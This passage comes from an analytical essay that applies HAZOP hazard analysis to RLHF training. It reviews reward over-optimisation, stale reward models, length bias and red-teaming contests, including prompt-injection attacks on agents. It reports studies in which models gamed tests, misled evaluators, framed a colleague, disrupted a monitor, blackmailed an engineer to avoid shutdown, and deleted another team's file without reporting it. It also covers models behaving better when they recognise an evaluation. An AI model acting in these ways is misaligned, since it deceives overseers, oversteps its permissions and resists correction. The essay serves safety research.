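The check also takes little work. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests reading 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of all samples are faulty, the chance that none of the 100 is faulty is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But the person reading them has to know that the reasoning should not be there, and a worksheet row could record this. Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

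Such a test would help with rarer leaks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's later estimates of 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. At 0.2%, a sample of 100 would have only an 18% chance of including a faulty episode. Anthropic also said it had more than once found other sources of the leak after believing it had removed almost all of them.

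## Too much optimisation and a reward model that is out of date

Reward over-optimisation can happen without the kind of change or mistake that led to the reversed sign, the GPT-4o update and the leaked reasoning. Even with a reasonable reward model and the correct sign, training for too long can make the policy worse. The proxy reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure stops improving or falls. In the worksheet, the guidewords for this are MORE, applied to the policy's distance from its starting point, and LATE, applied to the retraining of the reward model.

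### The gold score rises, then falls

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because they would have to judge new answers throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used those labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

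They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged: it writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Picking answers this way still moves the output away from the starting policy, by

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score followed these two curves:

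Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b · log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each method's results, unrelated to the answers a and b in earlier formulas. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it still fitted the results at 60,000.

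The table gives a worked example of best-of-n with illustrative constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25. The proxy score is assumed to rise by one point per unit of d, because proxy scores in the experiments eventually grew roughly linearly with d.

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
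| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The gold score is the same at d = 1 and d = 3, but the proxy gain is three times as large at d = 3.

With the same constants, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 = 3, which is a KL divergence of about 400. The gain falls to zero at log d = 4, or about 3,000. If a developer estimates b as 0.20 when it is really 0.25, the formula puts the peak at log d = 4, and a developer who stops there has a policy that has lost everything it gained. A limit on KL divergence can therefore depend heavily on a constant that nobody can estimate without a gold score.

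Larger proxies had a smaller b, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Using four times as many labels also helped substantially, but going over the same labels four times made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. LESS data is therefore a separate hazard that extra passes do not fix. The worksheet has a parameter for passes through the labels but none for the number of labels or the size of the reward model, and both are clear omissions.

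In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Developers can't avoid overoptimisation by doing without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied it in methods such as DPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

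However, the gold score does not always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a KL penalty and found that the gold score levelled off. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600, then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. Across the four pairings of policy and reward model, 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain had no matching gold gain.

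The average stayed flat while the policies' behaviour changed greatly. When asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, policies trained against one reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Policies trained against another invented details much less often, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Both reward models were trained on preference data from the same pool and were equally accurate on test pairs, so a HAZOP team could not have predicted from the pipeline diagram which fault would appear.

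### A reward model that has only seen old answers

Fine-tuning moves the policy away from the answers that its reward model learned to score. A KL penalty slows this movement but, as *Controllable AI* (2026) points out, does not fix an out-of-date reward model.

The usual remedy is to collect labels on the new policy's answers and train a new reward model. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes doing this weekly. To test whether fresh labels helped, the researchers trained two policies with datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from early models. The other came in equal parts from those models, from answers that a reward model had selected, and from recently trained policies. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed dataset.

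Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) also describes weekly batches of labels, which supported five successive versions of the chat model. Meta collected labels on the latest model before each new round because reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on new kinds of answers. Some recent research uses much shorter intervals. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model once for every two policy updates. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trains a model to write critiques, updates the model that scores those critiques at every iteration, before it scores anything new. How soon an update counts as LATE therefore depends on how fast the policy is changing, so calendar time is a poor measure.

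Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of refreshing. If k reward models each cover an equal part of the distance d, each part adds (d/k)(a − b · log(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d(a − b · log d + b · log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, the gold gain is 5.0 with one reward model, 8.5 with two and 12.0 with four. Each doubling of the number of reward models adds about 3.5, so each further refresh adds less than the one before. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. The researchers had not tested either assumption.

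In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold reward model in place of human raters. Gains faded after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after several rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence.

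The researchers got better results when they refreshed the reward model using all the labels collected so far rather than only the newest ones. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also worked better than continuing from the last version, because a badly over-optimised policy often failed to recover. Refreshing the reward model after the policy has been badly over-optimised may therefore be too late unless the developers also discard that policy.

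Keeping every old label makes sense if preferences stay the same, as a gold model's do, but people's preferences can change. *Controllable AI* describes research in which giving older preference data exponentially less weight coped with such drift, while standard DPO got worse. So a reward model can become out of date because either the policy or people's preferences have changed, and the best use of old labels depends on which. A HAZOP team should probably give the two causes separate rows.

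Refreshing can also introduce faults. Meta trained the third version of its model only on answers from the second, and the third was worse at writing rhyming poems. Later versions also learned from the best answers of all the earlier ones, which Meta says solved the problem. Applying the guideword PART OF to the source of the answers would have been a reasonable way to prompt a search for this fault.

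### Longer answers and a penalty that overshoots

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to give longer answers higher scores regardless of their quality. The worksheet lists it under AS WELL AS, but a team that had made answer length a parameter would list it under MORE.

Gao and colleagues explain how the bias can arise even when the labels are correct. If longer answers are better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and the extra words no longer help. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training doubled the average answer length of one 8-billion-parameter model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words).

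In the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, answers in one pairing grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Answer length was associated with 14% to 30% of the proxy gain that the gold score did not support, so most of the over-optimisation came from something else.

The worksheet's safeguard against MORE was to penalise length, but in this study the penalty led to the opposite deviation, LESS. The researchers chose a penalty that kept answers within 4% of their original length in trial runs of 150 steps. After 600 steps, however, the answers had shrunk to 152 tokens, and judges liked them less than answers from training without a penalty.

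More careful corrections seem to work better than a length penalty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the reward, which kept answers at 1,178 tokens while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) changes how the reward model learns and also reports better results than the penalty.

Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, criticise earlier corrections for assuming that reward rises linearly with length, and fit a curve instead. The same criticism applies to the rule in the *Hitchhiker's Guide* of acting when the correlation between length and score exceeds 0.3. If scores rose with length up to 500 words and then fell just as steeply, the correlation could be zero, yet the policy would still pad its short answers.

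### Testing the remedies

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) groups the remedies for over-optimisation into several families, including estimating the reward model's uncertainty, retraining it, merging several models and separating length from quality. The comparison by Wang, Du and colleagues is useful because few studies test these remedies under the same conditions. Besides the length penalty, they tried an ensemble that used the lower of two reward models' scores, and several kinds of audit. In an audit, the gold score replaced the proxy score for some answers, usually with a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. Two language models then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's.

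| Remedy | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Audit 2% of answers, heavy fines | 67.2% |
| Audit 5% of answers, no fines | 68.0% |
| Audit 20% of answers, mild fines | 71.4% |
| Audit answers that the main reward model rates well above a second one | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| Ensemble of two reward models | 61.4% |

Both common automatic remedies did worse than no remedy. Frequent audits with small penalties did better than rare audits with large ones, perhaps because a few huge penalties made training erratic. Auditing only suspicious answers gave the highest win rate, although there was weak evidence that the policy learned to keep its answers just below the audit threshold.

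The run produced 307,200 answers, so auditing 20% of them means about 61,000 checks. Human raters would cost roughly $120,000 to $310,000 at the $2 to $5 per comparison quoted earlier. A stronger model could do the checks for much less, as the gold models did here, but the HAZOP team would then have to ask how that model could be wrong.

Another safeguard is to test the reward model on a fixed set of labelled pairs. *Llama 2* treats higher accuracy on such a test as translating directly into a better chat model, other things being equal. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that higher accuracy often does not lead to a better policy. They trained policies for creative writing, using language models as judges in place of ordinary reward models. Training one kind of judge raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from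 the trained judge reached a gold rating of 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy that learned from the untrained judge.

The more accurate judge gave better results if the developer stopped optimising early, but worse results otherwise. Larger judges generally gave better results. The gold model in this study had learned from Reddit votes, so its ratings may not match careful readers' opinions of the stories. Even so, the result is awkward for HAZOP, because "rank new pairs of answers as the raters would" had seemed a suitably narrow, testable intent for a reward model.

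Developers can forecast some effects before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, took answers from the current policy and scored them with the reward model before and after an edit. Their forecast for any feature of the answers, such as the number of headings, is

change in feature ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr)

Here f is the amount of the feature in an answer, Δr is how much the edit changes that answer's score, and κ is a fitted constant. Cov is the covariance among answers to the same prompt, which is positive when answers with more of the feature gain more from the edit. The researchers fixed their forecasts before 54 training runs. All 20 changes with a consistent forecast went in the predicted direction.

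They were less successful at forecasting harm. They correctly ranked the edits by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking of their experimental edits had reversed, though the ranking of three realistic upgrades held. A HAZOP team could use this method to fill in the consequence column with "more headings" or "longer answers", but would still need a long training run to measure the resulting harm.

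### The right setting with no safe range

The worksheet covers over-optimisation well. The rows for MORE distance and a LATE reward model each identify a cause and lead to a safeguard independently. A team without hindsight would almost certainly have written both rows, since MORE is among the first guidewords anyone tries on a quantity. But the guidewords would have led the GPT-2 project's developers to a hazard they already knew about, since they were already using a KL penalty and collecting fresh labels in 2019, three years before Gao and colleagues published their curves.

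The safeguards are where the analysis runs into trouble. "Stop at a set KL divergence" is an incomplete instruction without a number. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closest to supplying one. They show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The limit should therefore grow in step with log(pM), where p describes how widely each comparison applies to other prompts. Ten times as many labels would raise the limit by only 2.3.

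Nobody knows p for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons (M), log(pM) is 12.6 if p is 1 and 5.7 if p is 0.001. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the first policy collapsed only when the KL divergence reached about 200, although its reward model had learned from only about 1,000 labelled prompts. This is far above log(pM), partly because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, but have not yet tested it with human labels or a trained policy.

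A process engineer facing an unknown limit would watch a gauge and stop when it moved the wrong way. The proxy reward can't be that gauge because it improves throughout. The worksheet's detection column lists a better one, in which people compare the policy's new answers with its old ones. If people prefer the older version 55% of the time, a check needs nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this, at a cost of about $1,600 to $3,900. Twelve such checks in a run would cost up to $47,000, which a large developer could afford. The checks would find the peak only after the policy had passed it, so the developer would also have to save earlier versions.

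In research, a gold model reveals over-optimisation, but companies have to notice it in other ways. Anthropic's researchers describe early policies that gave the same exaggerated response to almost any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness, so the guidewords MORE and LESS both apply to the same run. They had collected the harmlessness data by asking raters to pick the more harmful answer, so the labels showed what to avoid but gave few examples of a thoughtful refusal. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

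The policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the labelled data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the range. A developer can compare the policy's scores with the labelled data at any point in training without a gold model or new labels, so this check belongs in the worksheet's detection column. It shows when the reward model is scoring unfamiliar answers, but people still have to read those answers to find out whether they are worse.

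## Harm when every stage works as designed

Over-optimisation still involves a deviation, but two experiments cast doubt on HAZOP's assumption that a deviation causes every harm. In one, ordinary RLHF made models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right. In the other, models that learned to cheat on programming tests went on to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming.

### Wrong answers that people approve

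*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

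The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from people who judged similar answers and arguments with no time limit, and the other from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

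Thirty-five native English speakers hired through a freelancing site judged the answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. Nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
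|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgements after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Approval rose although the outputs were hardly more correct than before. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not become lazy. The result is least certain for programming, where the p-value was 0.049 and there were only ten evaluators.

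Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its incorrect programs also became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In the paper's example, a program written after RLHF passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its error was easier to find.

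People's opinion of the answers rose along with the proxy reward, unlike in over-optimisation. The worksheet recommends having people compare the policy's new answers with its old ones, but in this experiment they would probably have preferred the new ones. Reading samples is also less reliable here because the samples can persuade the developers too.

### What it pays to be right

Simple arithmetic shows why training might favour persuasion. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

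approval = c · t + (1 − c) · f

Suppose that half the model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60.5%. If the model becomes more persuasive and raters approve 65% of its wrong answers, overall approval rises to 72.5%. If raters still approved only 41% of wrong answers, the model would have to get 81% of its answers right to reach the same approval, which may be much harder to learn.

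The incentive to answer correctly also weakens as f rises. Each extra percentage point of correct answers adds t − f points of approval, which falls from 0.39 at the start to 0.15 once f reaches 65%.

None of this requires a fault in any stage, at least as the worksheet describes the stages. In the worksheet, the reward model is meant to rank new answers as the raters would. In the programming task, the two-test reward agreed with an evaluator's judgement almost as well as another evaluator did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with evaluators' judgements.

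The closest row in the worksheet applies LESS to time per comparison, with the predicted result that hurried raters will favour whatever looks good at a glance. That may well describe visitors to Chatbot Arena. But the people who supplied the training data for the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and false approvals rose by 24 points with that model too. The evaluators who approved the wrong answers did have a time limit, so more time might have helped them spot the errors.

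The question-answering results call for caution because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the standard version of Llama 2, the model that Wen and colleagues trained, can take in only 4,096 at once. If the model received only part of a passage, it sometimes could not have found the right answer and could improve only its argument. A HAZOP team would then find a deviation after all by applying the guideword PART OF to the policy's input. The programming result does not have this problem, though its reward was a deliberately crude imitation of a human check.

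### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

Reward hacking means satisfying a task's checks while violating its purpose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) reported that models that learned to reward hack on Anthropic's own programming tasks then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. The researchers had told the models about the available cheats beforehand, either in the prompt or through additional training on invented documents that described them.

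Because outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Two were from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, as described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models were given programming-contest problems with three loopholes. One let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, and another let it quit with a success signal before the tests could fail.

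Six evaluations then measured wider misbehaviour. These are the results for the two Olmo models after they had learned about the cheats from about 70,000 invented documents. The researchers trained each model twice.

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Average of all six evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
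| Olmo 32B, first | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The averages make the misbehaviour look more general than it was. In the first run, the evaluation about framing a colleague accounts for 84% of the total. The larger model misbehaved significantly more than a version trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The comparison is less clear for the smaller model, because the version trained without loopholes also got slightly worse.

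The GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In a version that accidentally combined documents and prompts, the largest model's average misbehaviour was lower than before. For two of the models, the documents raised average misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than from earning rewards for it.

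A HAZOP team that wrote the intent as "reward programs that solve the problem" would probably find the cheating within minutes, because it is an obvious case of OTHER THAN to an experienced programmer. If the team wrote "reward programs that pass the tests" instead, the cheating matches the intent, so it is not a deviation. But even a team that found the cheating would write "the model cheats on programming tasks" in the consequence column. No guideword leads from that entry to framing a colleague, and even a team that suspected some wider effect could not have told which of the four models would show it.

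### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that misbehaviour spread less when the training prompts described the cheating as permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting. This may be because a model rewarded for something it was allowed to do learns only that behaviour, rather than learning to break rules in general.

The open-model experiment did not clearly confirm the finding. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on Olmo 7B, ranging from asking it to cheat to telling it not to. The model learned to cheat under all six, and learned fastest when asked to. Their results for wider misbehaviour were unclear, and on two evaluations the highest rates came from runs with inoculation prompts. In a separate study of the technique, Anthropic reported that choosing an effective prompt in advance may be difficult and that longer training sometimes weakened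 the effect. It also cited work by Tan and colleagues in which inoculation prevented this kind of spread.

The worksheet has no parameter for the instructions in the training prompt. Adding one would be worthwhile, because applying REVERSE to it would identify a real fault, a prompt that forbids what the reward encourages. The team would probably recommend closing the loophole, which is right. If it could not find every loophole, it might recommend a sterner prohibition. The inoculation results suggest that this could make the spread worse, and that telling the model cheating is allowed could reduce it, but few teams would list that as a safeguard.

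A higher KL penalty might also make cheating harder to detect. Olmo 7B cheated at similar rates with no penalty and with β at 0.02, but with the penalty, the cheating was more often missing from its written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues compared only two pairs of runs and do not claim that the penalty caused the difference. Still, a team that recommends raising β should check for this effect.

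### Rewriting the design intent

A defender of HAZOP could reply that a team using the guidewords misses these hazards only because the intents are badly written. If the intent is "the reward rises only when the answer is correct", applying OTHER THAN leads directly to a reward that rises when the answer merely looks correct. The team can correct the intent when it checks the intended operation at the start of SHARD.

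Wen and colleagues provide some support for the reply. When they rewarded true correctness instead of apparent correctness, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So a pipeline can meet the better intent, at least for questions with known answers.

Developers could also collect wrong answers from the model before and after training and compare the share that raters approve. With about 65 wrong answers from each version, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 41% to 65% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each judgement of an answer, so this check would cost less than $400, making it one of the best-value entries in the worksheet's detection column.

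Evaluators approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs even before RLHF, so any pipeline that uses human raters violates the new intent from the start. Because the row for this deviation applies to every such pipeline, it is not much help until someone measures how large the deviation is and estimates how large it may become.

For many questions, such as whether to leave a job or how to comfort a friend, nobody can supply the correct answer. The team would have to replace "correct" with something like "what a careful rater would choose". This restores the worksheet's original intent, which persuasive answers can satisfy.

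Even a question with a checkable answer needs a reliable check. Replacing two simple tests with all 34 would catch many of the faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but an object that counts as equal to anything would still pass every test. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that people and language models can both be unreliable at spotting such cheats. His benchmark therefore plants known loopholes in programming and command-line tasks, so that software can tell when a model has used one. This is a good way to measure a model's tendency to cheat, but it cannot find the loopholes that developers left by accident.

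### How often models cheat now

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for AI agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent that was supposed to free some shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The table adds rates from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

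| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for two Google models differ almost eightfold, so the rate seems to depend a good deal on how a developer trains each model. The best results are encouraging, but they apply only to these scenarios. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five models in UK AISI's tests of hacking ability had taken forbidden shortcuts. When testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models called them wrong less than half the time. AISI regards its measurements as lower bounds, because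 the language model that looks for cheating may miss some.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In one of Golechha and colleagues' models, prompts that mentioned an evaluation reduced misbehaviour more than prompts that asked for good behaviour. The differences were small and the study covered only two models, so the result is only a reason for caution about low rates of misbehaviour.

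Cheating can spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat later cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. Labelling the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and most agents still copied it. Rejecting bad work is a common safeguard, but in these experiments other agents could still read the rejected work.

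### Fixes that carry over and fixes that do not

An analyst cannot tell from a low cheating rate what a model learned from any cheating it got away with in training. Even a carefully written design intent doesn't tell the analyst how the model will behave elsewhere, because it describes only a stage of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical alignment fine-tuning but came out with different values, because each had earlier trained on documents about a different specification of how it should behave. An analyst comparing the two fine-tuning stages would find the same data and settings.

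Anthropic encountered the problem when its Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a faulty reward was responsible and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas the model used tools and acted on its own.

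Guidewords would have helped here. Applying PART OF to the prompt mix leads a team to ask which uses of the model the safety data leaves out, and anyone who knew that Claude would act as an agent could have answered. The corresponding safeguard was to add descriptions of tools to the existing prompts, which substantially reduced the misbehaviour even though the tools were no help with the requests.

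Choosing examples to fill the gap was harder. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and averaged the results of three tests that tempt a model to misbehave.

| Additional training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens in which the model resists similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with answers that explain the model's values | About 3% |
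| 85 million tokens of the improved answers | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which the model advises people facing dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to match Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Every example in the second row shows the right behaviour, so a HAZOP team would have found nothing wrong with that dataset, yet it barely helped. Conversations about other people's dilemmas worked much better, although they look less relevant and there were far fewer of them. Someone could now add "explains its reasons" to the design intent, but only because of what the experiments found.

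Training on cases that resemble a test can also make the test a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Such training reduced misbehaviour on the dilemmas but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The same problem could affect the flattery test that the worksheet recommends as a condition of release. Developers who train on similar questions could pass it without making the model much less sycophantic elsewhere.

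Some fixes work beyond the settings in which they were developed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks. A HAZOP could help developers reach that point by identifying a hazard that someone then learns to measure. It might have done this for flattery, but it would not have identified the hazard of a model framing a colleague.

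Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, at the end of 2026, alignment training still often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team at Anthropic now puts more effort into tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes and monitoring models' internal activity. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so it is riskier to rely on what they write.

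## An audit for a hidden objective, and what red-teaming finds

Researchers discovered by testing trained models, not by studying the pipeline, that learning to cheat on programming tests can lead a model to frame a colleague. The main advantage of red-teaming is that a tester sees the combined result of every stage, whether or not anyone understands how the stages interact, and can notice behaviour that nobody thought to list. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated red-teamer that helped reveal a "spiritual bliss" state into which Claude 4 models could drift. A HAZOP team probably would not have written a row for that state. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had also noticed something that nobody had asked them to check.

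### From open-ended probing to set scenarios

Early red-teaming exercises placed few constraints on testers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation. The workers chose their own topics and decided what counted as harmful. They made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% successful. Most of the common attacks were predictable, such as attempts to draw out hate speech, but small clusters on animal abuse and subtle misinformation surprised the researchers.

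This freedom left gaps. The models' training data included some Python code, but no worker asked for a harmful program. About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, and some used a template to produce insults quickly because they were paid per set of conversations. Anthropic's staff knew of a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. People also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement with each other and the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

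The gaps could also affect training. Anthropic trained a reward model for harmlessness on the workers' choices between pairs of answers, so its training data included no comparisons about harmful code. In HAZOP terms, incomplete red-teaming had caused a PART OF deviation in the prompt mix.

Public competitions are now much larger and give attackers set scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest on the same platform. Both contests tested whether attackers could make AI agents break their rules or act against their users.

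| | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 324 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 38,961 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 35%, by the attackers' own ratings | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models tested | 12 | 22 | 13 |
| Task | Open-ended | 44 set scenarios | 41 set scenarios |

In the 2026 contest, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. Successes came at a roughly constant rate throughout, so the participants were probably far from running out of attacks that worked. A HAZOP team has no comparable way to tell from its finished worksheet how much it has missed.

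Set scenarios make the results easier to check but give attackers less freedom than before. The 2026 attackers knew which harmful action they had to cause, so their contest thoroughly tested 41 hazards that had already been identified but was unlikely to reveal new ones.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team records who might cause a failure (an attacker or an ordinary user), how they would do it, what weakness allows it and what harm follows. The team starts from possible harms and works backwards, much as Pumfrey learned to do with the braking system. Software helps the team test more widely, while people look for kinds of harm that existing benchmarks do not measure. This process is far more organised than the ad hoc review in the Poznan experiments, so those experiments are weak evidence of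 how HAZOP would compare with a professional red team.

The entries for causes are less helpful for fixing the training. In two of Microsoft's case studies, the recorded weakness is insufficient safety training. That may well be true, but developers cannot work out from it whether to change the prompts, the raters' instructions or the reward.

### Criticism of coverage and consistency

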